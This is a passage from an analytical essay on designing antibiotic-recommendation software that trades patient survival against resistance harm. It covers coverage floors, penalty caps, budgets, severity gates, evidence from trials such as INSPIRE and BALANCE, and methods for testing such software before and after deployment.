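| Broad drug for everyone | 100 | 95.4% | 90% | 0.46 |

Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy in a constrained process may have to choose at random and may depend on the mix of starting conditions. Both happen here when the target is 91%. The program gives the broad drug to two high-risk patients and to a third with a probability of 22%, although all ten need it equally. A patient's treatment also depends on who else is in the hospital. If only five of the hundred patients were high-risk, the average would be 92.5% with the narrow drug alone, so none of the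 five would get the broad one.

The floor avoids this because all ten high-risk patients get the broad drug. Also giving it to the other 90 would save only 0.09 more lives. If the drug were a carbapenem, those 90 courses would cause about 0.3 deaths among other people, using the lower estimate of its harm.

### Antibiotic budgets

A hospital can also limit how many courses of each drug it uses. Corbin and colleagues simulated this with predictions that they call personalised antibiograms. They trained models on records from Stanford emergency departments to predict whether each of 12 drugs or combinations would be active in a given patient. They then assigned treatments to 770 patients at once by solving

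$$\max \sum_i \sum_j \phi_{ij}s_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_{ij}=1, \quad \sum_i s_{ij}=K_j.$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the predicted coverage of treatment $j$ for patient $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the patient receives that treatment and 0 otherwise. $K_j$ is the budget for treatment $j$, initially set to the number of times doctors had used it.

With the same budget as the doctors, the program achieved 85.9% coverage, compared with their 84.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Boston bladder-infection data, it achieved 90.4%, a clear improvement on the doctors' 88.1%. Corbin and colleagues then tightened the budgets for broad drugs. At Stanford, the program could replace 40% of piperacillin-tazobactam prescriptions with cefazolin before total coverage fell to the doctors' level.

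This is good evidence that better predictions can reduce broad-spectrum use without lowering average coverage, but weak evidence that every patient would be safe, because gains for some patients can offset losses for others. The program set no minimum coverage for individual patients and counted a missed infection equally whether the patient was in shock or mildly ill. Corbin and colleagues acknowledge that some infections are more critical to treat than others and suggest accounting for this in future work.

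A budget works like a penalty whose size depends on scarcity. The best allocation can be found by subtracting a set number of points from each drug's coverage, the same for every patient, and then giving each patient the drug with the highest result. If the hospital in the example had only five broad courses, five of the ten high-risk patients would go without one, although it would raise each patient's coverage by 45 points. This equals a penalty of one death for every 22 courses, about 280 times the average harm from resistance. The budget would impose this penalty even if the drug did almost no ecological harm.

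Patients also arrive one at a time. Suppose the hospital has ten broad courses for the month and gives one to anybody who would gain even a point of coverage. The first ten patients use them all, and on average only one of them is high-risk. The other nine high-risk patients receive the narrow drug, and total deaths from inactive treatment rise from 0.55 to about 0.95, even though the hospital uses the same number of courses. Once the courses run out, the implicit penalty is unlimited, because no gain in coverage is large enough for a patient to receive the broad drug.

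Corbin and colleagues say that a solved allocation could guide later recommendations, though their procedure is not meant for direct use on patients who arrive in sequence. In the example, the hospital could require a five-point gain in coverage to use the broad drug throughout the month, which would reserve it for high-risk patients whenever they arrived. If 12 of these patients arrived instead of ten, the hospital should exceed the budget. A budget can help the hospital notice that use has risen, but it should not stop a patient from getting the only drug that meets the minimum coverage.

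### Choosing between a cap and a floor

A floor can make the advice change abruptly. Suppose a narrow drug has 90.1% coverage for a patient in shock and the only alternative has 99%. With a 90% floor, the patient gets the narrow drug. If new laboratory data lower its coverage to 89.9%, he gets the other one, and his chance of survival rises by almost 0.9 points because resistance to the narrow drug has increased slightly. A capped score also switches drugs at some point, but only when the two score about equally, and the switch can never change estimated survival by more than the cap.

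A coverage floor and a cap on the penalty are vulnerable to different prediction errors. If a model overstates every drug's coverage by ten points, a drug with a true coverage of 82% passes a 90% floor. The cap is unaffected because the differences between drugs stay the same. But a cap also requires an estimate of how much coverage improves survival. If the program used a mistaken estimate of only 0.1 extra deaths per hundred inactive treatments in septic shock, the man's 36.5 points of coverage would count for less than 0.04 points of survival. That is well within the cap, so the program could recommend cefazolin, which a 90% floor would still exclude.

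Minimum coverage is easier to check against what happens to patients than a cap on the penalty. A hospital can count how often the recommended drugs were active, and with 400 positive cultures it could measure a coverage of 90% with a standard error of 1.5 points. An auditor can easily confirm from the program's records that no recommendation was more than 0.2 points below the best estimate, as a cap requires. But confirming that patients lost no more than that would take a trial of more than half a million people if 8% of them died.

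I would use both a floor to exclude drugs and a capped score to rank the rest. The cap would stop the 90.1% drug from outranking the 99% drug, and the floor would protect the man if the program gave coverage too little weight. But a floor that varies with severity can fail along with the cap. If the program misclassifies septic shock as a mild infection, it may both give coverage too little weight and remove the floor, so a doctor should be able to set the severity by hand.

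## Switching the penalty off in severe illness and charging it later

If a program misclassifies septic shock as a mild infection, a doctor can correct the severity by hand, but this helps only if the program then reduces the penalty. A severity gate is a rule that shrinks or removes the penalty as the patient's illness becomes more dangerous. TREAT gets much of this effect without one because it measures the patient's benefit in survival, but a program that scores drugs in other units needs a gate.

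### The Liverpool algorithm

Howard and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Liverpool, built a gate into their algorithm for urinary infections. It gives each drug the value

$$U = c\,(O + K + G), \qquad G = w\,e^{ab}.$$

Here $c$ is the drug's predicted coverage. $O$ rises as the predicted risks of *C. difficile* infection and other side effects fall. $K$ adds up the drug's fixed characteristics, such as whether WHO lists it as an Access drug, whether it comes as a tablet and what it costs. $G$ is the safety term and applies only to drugs with an intravenous form. It depends on the patient's severity score, $a$, which runs from 0 to 3, and on a constant, $b$, which adjusts for the score's scale and equals 1 in the study. The safety term grows from $w$ in the mildest illness to about $20w$ in the most severe.

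The weights came from 49 British clinicians, including 15 infection specialists and nine intensive-care doctors. They took about nine minutes on average to rank 13 fictional antibiotics by suitability for a urinary infection, and a statistical model estimated each feature's influence on the rankings. Toxicity counted most against a drug, being specific to urinary infections counted most in its favour, and cost hardly mattered. The drugs differed in six features but not in coverage, so the clinicians never had to decide how much coverage they would give up to spare a broader drug. The strength of the gate depends on how much they liked drugs with an intravenous form, which is at best an indirect measure of how many patients die when treatment fails.

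Howard and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 336 Boston emergency patients with positive urine cultures. It chose an active drug for 83.6% of them, compared with 79.5% for the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much larger for active Access drugs, which the algorithm chose in 75.6% of cases and the doctors in 11.9%. The algorithm mainly chose nitrofurantoin for the mildest cases and piperacillin-tazobactam for the most severe, so the gate worked in the intended direction.

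Only 35 of the patients were in the most severe group, which is too few to show the gate is reliable. The study measured severity by the urgency score that nurses assign on arrival, whatever the illness. A third of the patients had no recorded symptoms suggesting a urinary infection. Because "no antibiotic" was not an option, the study could not test whether the gate would stop a program from withholding treatment.

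### A gate that only rescales

Howard and colleagues' formula does not guarantee that the most severely ill patients get the drug most likely to work. Suppose one intravenous drug has 95% coverage and another has 80%. The stronger drug scores 2 on everything else, $O + K$, and the weaker one scores 5 because it is an Access drug with fewer side effects. At the highest severity, a weight of 0.5 makes the safety term about 10, so the stronger drug scores 0.95 × 12.0, or 11.4, and the weaker one scores 0.80 × 15.0, or 12.0. With a weight of 1, the stronger drug scores higher, by 21.0 to 20.1. It ranks first only when the weight is above about 0.7.

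In septic shock, losing 15 points of coverage causes about 1.5 extra deaths per hundred patients, if every hundred inactive treatments cause ten extra deaths. The gate can allow this loss because it adds the same amount to both drugs, which reduces the relative importance of their other features but never removes it. With a weight of 1, the algorithm could still choose a drug with 11 points less coverage at the highest severity.

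The man with septic shock is safer than this example suggests because his two drugs differ so much in coverage. The table uses a weight of 1 and the same invented scores for everything else (2 for piperacillin-tazobactam and 5 for cefazolin).

| Severity entered | Safety term | Value of piperacillin-tazobactam | Value of cefazolin | Drug chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | Cefazolin |
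| 1 | 2.7 | 4.45 | 4.47 | Cefazolin |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 | Piperacillin-tazobactam |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 14.5 | Piperacillin-tazobactam |

He gets the right drug if the nurse puts him in either of the top two categories, and the wrong one otherwise.

Changing the severity score could unintentionally weaken the gate. Howard and colleagues suggest that hospitals use whichever score suits them and adjust $b$ to match. A hospital using a 20-point score might set $b$ to 0.15, so that the safety term again grows about twentyfold. If another department then used the 0-to-3 triage score without changing $b$, the term would grow by only 57% between the mildest patient and the sickest.

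In severe illness, the gate could even favour drugs that have no intravenous form. Howard and colleagues want each hospital or specialty to derive its own weights, and in their survey GPs and infection specialists preferred drugs with an oral form to drugs with an intravenous one. If a group's weight on the intravenous form came out negative, the published formula would give the safety term to drugs without one, and the bonus would still grow with severity. With a weight of −0.5, nitrofurantoin would gain 10 points at the highest severity and piperacillin-tazobactam would gain none. The man could then be offered nitrofurantoin, which does not treat bacteria in the blood. A designer can prevent this by requiring the weight to be positive.

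As the safety term grows, the formula gives less relative weight not only to resistance but also to toxicity and *C. difficile*, which harm the patient. In the most severe group, the algorithm used gentamicin more often, the drug linked to kidney injury in the Scottish surgical patients. Some extra risk to the kidneys is worth accepting for better coverage in shock. But a gate meant to protect the patient should remove only the penalties for harm to other people, so that the program still weighs the drug's risks to the patient against its benefits.

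A stricter gate would set the resistance penalty to zero above a severity threshold and rank the drugs by the patient's expected survival, taking side effects into account. For patients above that threshold, the weights could then not affect the choice of drug, even if the designers had set them badly.

### Time limits by severity

Sepsis guidelines also have gates, mostly on how long a doctor may wait before giving an antibiotic. In the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, as the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) presents it, these depend on how ill the patient is and how likely an infection is. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) relies mainly on NEWS2, a score from 0 to 20 based on breathing, oxygen levels, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* gives the time limits for high-risk and low-risk patients,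 and NICE's chart *Evaluating and managing risk of severe illness or death* gives the three-hour limit.

| Guideline | Patient | Time allowed before antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving Sepsis Campaign | Septic shock, even if only possible | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
| Surviving Sepsis Campaign | Probable or definite sepsis, no shock | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
| Surviving Sepsis Campaign | Possible sepsis, no shock | Up to 3 hours, for rapid tests |
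| Surviving Sepsis Campaign | Infection unlikely, no shock | Hold off and monitor closely |
| NICE | NEWS2 of 7 or more | 1 hour |
| NICE | NEWS2 of 5 or 6 | Up to 3 hours |
| NICE | NEWS2 of 1 to 4 | Up to 6 hours |

A patient who probably has sepsis but is not in shock, with a NEWS2 of 6, should get an antibiotic within an hour under the international guideline but may wait up to three under NICE's. If each hour of delay causes between 0 and 0.5 extra deaths per hundred such patients, the two extra hours could cause anywhere from no extra deaths to one per hundred. The evidence does not show which guideline is right. A program that used NICE's limits would let more people wait, and Pathology in Practice's *Updated NICE guidance recommends more targeting of antibiotics to combat sepsis* reported that the move to NEWS2 would probably place more patients in the slower groups.

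NICE bases the decision on more than the total score. A patient with a score of 5 or 6 counts as high risk if lactate is above 2 millimoles per litre or the kidneys are failing, since both suggest that organs are short of blood. If a single measurement contributes three points, the doctor has to judge whether the infection caused that result. Staff recalculate the score as the patient's condition changes, and once a doctor decides to give antibiotics, they must give them without further delay. A program needs the same exceptions because the total can be moderate even when one organ is failing badly.

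Neither guideline treats severity as a reason to give the broadest drug. Even for patients in shock, the international panel suggests leaving out drugs against anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen, unless the patient has a specific risk, such as an abdominal infection. Hallie Prescott, who helped lead the guideline, explained in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that these drugs also deplete healthy gut bacteria, and that patients can do worse as a result. Because this harm falls on the patient, the argument still applies when a gate has switched off the penalty for harm to others.

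### The INSPIRE trials

The best evidence on gates from real patients comes from four American trials called INSPIRE. They tested a prompt in the hospital's ordering system that could appear when a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic for a patient outside intensive care. The software estimated the patient's risk of infection with the resistant bacteria the drug was meant to cover. If the risk was below 10%, the prompt recommended a narrower drug, and the doctor could accept with one click or keep the original order. The gate had two conditions, that the patient was not critically ill and that a resistant infection was unlikely, and it used no penalty weight.

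*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial that randomly assigned 59 hospitals to usual stewardship or to prompts combined with education and feedback for doctors. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman, 2024) reported a parallel trial in the same hospitals. Two later trials in 92 hospitals, reported in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue* (2025) and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025), followed the same plan.

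| Infection | Patients | Reduction in broad-spectrum use, first three days | Main safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 28% | 6.7% moved to intensive care with prompts, 6.9% without |
| Urinary tract | 127,403 | 17% | Mean time to intensive care 6.6 and 7.0 days in the two groups |
| Skin and soft tissue | 118,562 | 28% | No sign of longer stays or earlier transfer to intensive care |
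| Abdominal | 198,480 | 35% | Stays no longer; result on intensive care unclear |

In the abdominal trial, the hazard ratio for transfer to intensive care was 1.10 (interval 0.99 to 1.23). The published conclusion is that the prompts did not increase these transfers, but the interval includes increases of up to 23%.

The pneumonia results show why a well-designed gate can be safe. The program classed more than 96% of patients as low risk, and fewer than 2% of those later had a culture that grew a resistant bacterium. About one patient in ten avoided a broad drug because of the program. If 2% of them had a resistant infection, about two in every thousand patients would have received an inactive drug. At seven extra deaths per hundred inactive treatments, the high end of the range for sepsis without shock, this would cause 1.4 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. The gate kept the effect too small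 for the trial to detect.

Deaths were not among the planned safety outcomes, but the results hardly changed when Gohil and colleagues counted each death as a transfer to intensive care. A more serious gap is that the main analysis excluded anyone who moved to intensive care within two days of admission. A severity gate is most likely to have failed in these patients, because they looked well enough for a narrower drug and then deteriorated. Adding back the patients who moved on the second day made little difference, but those who moved on the first day remained excluded.

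An expert panel chose the 10% threshold, and Gohil and colleagues suggest that a higher one might also have been safe, but there is reason for caution. For a patient whose risk is just under 10%, choosing the narrower drug lowers the chance of coverage by almost ten percentage points, which means 0.2 to 0.7 extra deaths per hundred patients in sepsis without shock. Sparing a carbapenem could justify a harm of that size, but it is 12 to 43 times the average harm from a course of antibiotics. The threshold worked well because most patients were far below it, so a hospital where many patients have a risk of 8% or 9% should not expect the same results.

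Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, looked separately at 36,861 patients with cancer from the four trials. Doctors often give these patients broad drugs because weakened immunity can hide the signs of a serious infection. Broad-spectrum use fell by 17% to 27% with the prompts, and transfers to intensive care and deaths were similar with and without them. Among those with pneumonia, 184 of 2,431 died in hospital with the prompts and 165 of 2,427 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with about two extra deaths per hundred patients. Only 2% to 6% of the patients had a severe shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, so the analysis provides little evidence about the patients with cancer who are most at risk from an inactive drug.

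### When the gate misses sepsis

A gate protects only the patients it classifies as severely ill. Many hospitals already run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and a designer might use that estimate to decide when to switch the penalty off.

The best-known example in the United States is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is part of a widely used hospital records system and recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. It seemed to rely partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. A gate based on such a score would tend to open after the doctor had acted, too late to influence the first antibiotic.

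An updated version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, with large differences between institutions and many false alarms. But in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same version had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay and only 0.62 when judged on each prediction. A program choosing the first antibiotic must use the prediction available at that moment, so the lower figure better indicates how a gate would perform.

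Missed cases are the main danger. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a test in which a widely used commercial model detected only 33% of sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays. If a program had switched off its penalty only after an alert from that model, it would have applied the full penalty to two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

False alarms matter much less for a gate that silently changes a ranking than for alerts that ward staff must respond to. Counted by prediction, the updated Epic model produced about 24 false alerts for every true one, which would exhaust those staff. Assuming average harm per course, switching from cefazolin to piperacillin-tazobactam after all 25 alerts would cause about 0.004 deaths through resistance. If the one true case resembled the man with septic shock, the switch would save 0.0365 lives, about nine times as many.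 The drugs' side effects would reduce this advantage but probably not reverse it.

The answer changes for a carbapenem. Suppose the drug adds 30 percentage points of coverage for the one true case and nothing for the others. The 25 courses would then save 0.03 lives and cause between 0.09 and 0.38 deaths among other people. A sensitive alert can therefore switch off the penalty for ordinary broad-spectrum drugs, but a last-line drug should require stronger evidence, such as an earlier resistant infection in a patient with confirmed shock.

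Alert systems may still save lives by helping clinicians recognise sepsis sooner. *Digital innovation in healthcare* followed 718,000 patients in English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for existing trends, deaths fell significantly in two of the three groups that introduced sepsis screening. The review that reported the missed cases also describes TREWS, a different alert used in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but clinicians may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to recognise and treat.

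In the safest arrangement, any one of an alert, low blood pressure, high lactate or a doctor's concern removes the penalty, and the absence of an alert never restores it. Missing measurements should count as a reason for caution, not as normal results. The choice of score also matters. The international guideline recommends NEWS2 and several similar scores over qSOFA for screening, yet Early-IDEAS uses qSOFA to set its coverage floors.

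### Jumps and exaggerated severity

Any threshold treats some nearly identical patients differently. In NEWS2, a pulse of 110 adds one point and a pulse of 111 adds two. A patient with a pulse of 110 and a total score of 6 may wait three hours for an antibiotic, but with a pulse of 111 the same patient would score 7 and should get it within one hour.

For drug choice, a designer can make the jump less abrupt by reducing the penalty gradually as severity rises. Howard and colleagues' safety term has a smooth formula, but in practice it nearly triples from one severity level to the next because their score has only four levels. A gradual reduction still leaves some penalty for patients just below the top of the scale, so the penalty should reach zero well before the level at which shock becomes likely.

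A gate also gives doctors a reason to record patients as sicker than they are, for example when they want meropenem and know that the program rules it out below a certain severity. This weakens the penalty and corrupts the records that later models learn from. If half the patients recorded as being in shock actually had sepsis without shock, with 9% mortality instead of 30%, the recorded mortality for shock would be 19.5%. A model trained on those records would underestimate the danger to patients who really were in shock.

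INSPIRE provides some evidence that this need not happen. Doctors could have avoided the pneumonia prompt by recording a different reason for the antibiotic, but there was no sign that they did. In the hospitals with prompts, doctors recorded pneumonia as the reason for 80.0% of patients who left with that diagnosis, compared with 80.4% in the others. They probably had no need to relabel, because anyone could override the prompt. Doctors who saw it switched only 12.5% of those patients to a narrower drug, and most of the effect came from doctors ordering fewer broad drugs in the first place. Letting doctors openly override the program has little downside and keeps the record of severity accurate.

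### Treating first and charging later

Another way to protect the patient is to delay the penalty. When treatment starts, the program ranks drugs by survival alone. It counts harm to others after 48 to 72 hours, when the laboratory has usually identified the bacterium and tested drugs against it:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{start}}(a) = S(a), \qquad \text{Score}_{\text{review}}(a) = S(a \mid \text{results}) - w\,r(a)\,d.$$

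$S(a)$ is the patient's chance of survival with drug $a$, $r(a)$ is the harm to others from each day of the drug, and $d$ is the number of treatment days left.

Delaying the penalty helps because laboratory results can change how much the choice of drug affects survival. On the first day, choosing cefazolin would lower survival for the man with septic shock by 3.65 percentage points. Suppose he starts on piperacillin-tazobactam and the laboratory then finds *E. coli* that both drugs kill. The drugs no longer differ in coverage, so most or all of the difference in survival disappears. The resistance penalty, which could have led to his death on the first day, can now safely move him to cefazolin. If the bacterium resists cefazolin, the survival term keeps him on the broader drug. After MERINO, though, a program should treat two drugs as equal based on a test result only if studies of patients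 support doing so.

Switching the penalty off at first means that every severely ill patient gets about two days of a broad drug. If the harm is proportional to the days of treatment, two days of an ordinary broad antibiotic would cause one death among other people per 21,700 patients treated, which is negligible next to the risk of giving an inactive drug to a patient in shock. Two days of a carbapenem would cause one death per 228 to 980 patients, equivalent to between 1 and 4.4 points of coverage. A designer might therefore keep a small penalty on the first dose of a last-line drug, to discourage its use when it adds almost no coverage.

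However, harm may not be proportional to the length of exposure. Gohil and colleagues note in the pneumonia trial that even brief exposure to broad drugs can raise a patient's risk of resistant bacteria and *C. difficile*. If most of the harm occurs in the first two days, applying the penalty later prevents less of it than the formula implies.

### Trials of narrowing and stopping

Applying the penalty later works only if doctors can safely narrow or stop treatment. The international guideline suggests narrowing even when final cultures are negative. It also suggests shorter rather than longer courses once doctors have controlled the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. The evidence for both suggestions has very low certainty.

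Trials of narrowing antibiotic treatment have been small. A French trial published in 2014 randomly assigned 116 intensive-care patients with severe sepsis to narrower treatment or to continuing the first drug. Mortality did not differ significantly, but patients whose treatment was narrowed spent more days on antibiotics, and 27% of them developed another infection, compared with 11% of the others. The Spanish SIMPLIFY trial, published in 2024, was more reassuring. It enrolled 344 patients with common gut bacteria in their blood who had started on drugs broad enough to cover *Pseudomonas*. Treatment cured 90% of those who switched to a narrower drug and 89% of those who did not. However, the trial was designed to rule out only a drop in cures of more than ten percentage points, so it cannot exclude a smaller drop that would matter in septic shock.

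The evidence on shorter courses is stronger. BALANCE, published in 2024, compared seven and 14 days of antibiotics in 3,608 patients with bloodstream infections, more than half of them in intensive care. Within 90 days, 14.5% of the seven-day group and 16.1% of the 14-day group had died. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 fewer deaths per hundred patients with the shorter course to 0.8 more. The best estimate is that patients lost nothing by stopping a week earlier. If so, there is no trade-off between them and anyone else. The trial excluded patients with severely weakened immunity, *Staphylococcus aureus* infections, or infections that need long treatment, such as heart-valve infections, so the result does not cover them.

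Blood tests can also guide the decision to stop antibiotics. Blood levels of procalcitonin usually rise in bacterial infection and fall during recovery. The British ADAPT-Sepsis trial, also published in 2024, enrolled 2,760 intensive-care patients with suspected sepsis and gave doctors daily advice based on procalcitonin, on C-reactive protein (a more general marker of inflammation) or on neither. Advice based on procalcitonin shortened treatment from 10.7 to 9.8 days, while advice based on C-reactive protein made no difference.

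ADAPT-Sepsis is weaker evidence of safety than its formal result suggests. After 28 days, 20.9% of the procalcitonin group had died, compared with 19.4% under usual care. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.2 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 5.3 more, just within the trial's margin of 5.4. Shortening treatment with an ordinary antibiotic by 0.9 days prevents about one death among other people per 49,000 patients treated. If stopping early caused one death per thousand patients, the policy would do far more harm than good. The higher mortality may well be chance, and earlier trials of procalcitonin were more favourable, but a program should treat a low result as a reason for the doctor to consider stopping, not as an instruction to stop. The international guideline suggests using procalcitonin together with clinical judgement to decide when to stop antibiotics, and suggests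 against using it to decide whether to start them.

### Negative cultures and missed reviews

Doctors often have no positive culture to guide the review. Suppose 100 men with septic shock each start a seven-day course of piperacillin-tazobactam, for a total of 700 days of treatment. If cultures confirm an infection in 35 of them, about the same rate as in the Toronto study, about 20 would have bacteria susceptible to cefazolin, and switching those men after two days would avoid 100 days of the broad drug. Whether another 325 days are avoided depends on what doctors do for the 65 men whose cultures are negative.

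A negative culture does not make the narrow drug safe, since some of these men have a bacterial infection that the culture missed, often because they had already received an antibiotic when the nurse took the sample. Recovery does not help much in choosing between the drugs either, because a man who improves on piperacillin-tazobactam would have done so whether or not his bacteria resisted cefazolin. His recovery is a better reason to shorten the course than to switch to a narrower drug, unless the doctors have found another cause for his illness and can stop antibiotics altogether.

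The penalty should therefore depend on new information, not on how much time has passed. If the man is still in shock after 72 hours and nobody knows what is infecting him, the two drugs differ in coverage almost as much as they did on the first day. A program that applied the full penalty then would repeat the error the delay was meant to prevent.

Applying the penalty later also fails when nobody carries out the review. CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* describes a follow-up of the INSPIRE trials that suggests this is common. Doctors started between 79% and 94% of broad-spectrum drugs in the first three days. If they had routinely narrowed treatment once the results arrived, broad-spectrum use from the fourth day should have been similar in hospitals with and without prompts. Instead, use after the third day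 was 11% to 23% lower in the hospitals with prompts. The researchers concluded that hospitals should invest in better first choices rather than rely mainly on narrowing later.

That conclusion suits the patients they studied, who were not critically ill and had a low risk of resistant infection. Starting them on a narrower drug adds little risk and avoids depending on a review that may never happen. For patients in shock, doctors have to choose the first drug for its coverage, so the hospital needs a way to make sure the review happens. The program can assign the review to a named doctor and send it to someone else if that doctor does not respond. The drug should continue in the meantime, because an automatic stop would withhold treatment from any patient whose doctor was busy.

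Even a hospital that never reviewed patients would do better to leave the penalty off at the start for an ordinary broad-spectrum antibiotic, because a full course still prevents far more deaths among patients in shock than it causes. A full course of a carbapenem does much more harm to other people, so missed reviews of last-line drugs can cancel much of the benefit of giving them early. A hospital with few staff for reviews should review patients on those drugs first.

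## Testing a system for overriding penalties

Caps, coverage floors and severity gates can fail unnoticed, for example when a program records septic shock as a bladder infection. Before the program advises on patients' treatment, a hospital or regulator can look for such failures by running it on past cases, whose laboratory results show which drugs would have worked.

### Rerunning past cases at different weights

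In a weight sweep, the tester runs the same patient records through the program several times, with the penalty weight set to zero, to its chosen value and to multiples of that value. The records need to include many patients in shock and contain only what the doctor knew when choosing the first drug. After each run, the tester lists every patient for whom the program's advice differs from its advice at zero and estimates how much the change lowers that patient's chance of survival. A reasonable pass mark is that no patient's chance falls by more than the tolerance at the chosen weight, and that no patient in shock loses more than 0.2 percentage points at ten times that weight.

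Each of the six patients in the invented cohort below can receive a narrow drug or an ordinary broad one. The hospital has set both the penalty for the broad drug and its tolerance at 0.016 percentage points of survival, the average harm of a course. The narrow drug carries no penalty. Inactive treatment causes ten extra deaths per hundred patients in shock, four in sepsis without shock and 0.05 in bladder infections. Patient 3 is in shock, but the program has recorded a bladder infection.

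| Patient | True condition | Extra coverage from the broad drug (points) | Survival gain, program's estimate (points) | Survival gain, independent estimate (points) | Multiple of the chosen weight at which the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Septic shock | 36.5 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 226 |
| 2 | Septic shock | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 19 |
| 3 | Septic shock, recorded as bladder infection | 13 | 0.0065 | 1.30 | 0.4 |
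| 4 | Sepsis without shock | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 5 | Sepsis without shock | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Bladder infection | 4.6 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.1 |

The sweep gives these results:

| Penalty weight | Patients switched to the narrow drug | Total survival given up, program's estimate (points) | Total survival given up, independent estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | 0 | 0 |
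| Chosen value | 3, 6 | 0.009 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 3, 5, 6 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 30 times | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.75 | 2.04 |
| 300 times | All | 4.40 | 5.69 |

The program fails at its chosen weight because patient 3 loses 1.3 points, about 80 times the tolerance. A program that subtracts a penalty from survival switches drugs only when it estimates that the patient will lose less than the penalty, so every switch looks justified by its own estimates. The tester therefore needs an independent estimate of the loss, with severity graded by a clinician who reads the chart without seeing the program's grade.

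The higher multiples show how much room there is for error in the weight. A cap of 0.2 points would keep patients 1, 2 and 4 on the broad drug at every multiple, but not patient 3.

Boominathan and colleagues in effect ran a weight sweep on data from women in Boston with bladder infections, but they reported only two averages for each setting, the share of inactive treatments and the share of second-line drugs. Those averages don't identify the women who lost an active drug. In septic shock, a reviewer should read every case in which the recommendation changed. The sample also has to be large, because finding no failures among 300 patients in shock is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%.

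Past cases cannot show how a different weight would have changed resistance, but a simulator like Lee and Blumberg's can give a rough idea.

### Raising severity alone

A monotonicity test checks that sicker patients never get weaker treatment. The tester takes real or invented cases and raises the severity score one level at a time, leaving everything else unchanged. The program fails if, at any step, the coverage of the recommended drug falls, the program switches from treating to waiting, or the permitted delay gets longer.

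Coverage has to mean the chance that a drug will treat this infection in this part of the body. Otherwise, the test could miss the nitrofurantoin error that a negative weight would cause in Howard and colleagues' formula, because nitrofurantoin is active against most urinary bacteria in the laboratory. Testing every severity level also exposes gaps in the rules. For example, Early-IDEAS sets no minimum coverage for a qSOFA score of exactly 2.

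The tester should also delete one measurement at a time, such as lactate, and check that the advice does not become weaker. This catches programs that treat a missing result as a normal one.

A program that gave every patient cefazolin, however ill, would pass this test, so passing is not enough. The weight sweep would detect such a program if the penalty were causing it to always choose cefazolin.

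### Showing how close the advice was to changing

Each recommendation comes with a break-even report. It lists the recommended drug, the drug with the highest coverage, the coverage of both, and how far the penalty would have to rise or fall to change the recommendation. For patient 1, the report would show that the program recommends piperacillin-tazobactam and would switch to cefazolin only if the penalty were 226 times as large. For patient 3, it would show that the program recommends the narrow drug for a bladder infection, which has 13 points less coverage than the highest-coverage drug. A doctor who can see that patient 3 is in shock would spot the mistake.

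The pass mark should depend on how uncertain the penalty is. For a carbapenem, the higher estimate of harm is about four times the lower. If a fourfold change in the penalty would reverse the advice, the evidence does not settle the choice. The program should then send the case to a specialist while treatment goes ahead.

The hospital also needs to know whether doctors understand the report. It could give them simulated cases, including some where the system recommends letting a penalty override life-saving treatment, and count how many of those recommendations they accept. If they reject 60 out of 60, the true acceptance rate is probably below 5%. Giving half the doctors only the final ranking would show how much the rest of the report helps.

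### What to measure after deployment

Patients, bacteria and prescribing habits change, so testing has to continue after doctors start using the program. Such testing is not yet common for medical AI. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports on 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

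Average coverage is a poor measure of whether a system overrides penalties when it should. Suppose a hospital treats 950 bladder infections and 50 confirmed infections with septic shock each year. A new program raises coverage for bladder infections from 86% to 88% but lowers it for shock from 94% to 70%. Average coverage rises from 86.4% to 87.1%, even though 12 more patients in shock receive an inactive drug. This causes about 1.2 extra deaths, while the better coverage for bladder infections saves about 0.01 lives.

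Deaths alone would not reveal the problem quickly either. Expected deaths among the patients in shock rise from 15.3 to 16.5, and chance can easily move the yearly count by three in either direction. Inactive treatments in the same patients rise from 3 to 15. If the hospital agreed in advance to switch the penalty off after eight inactive treatments in a year, it would almost certainly catch the change within that year. At the old rate, chance alone would trigger the rule in only about one year in a hundred.

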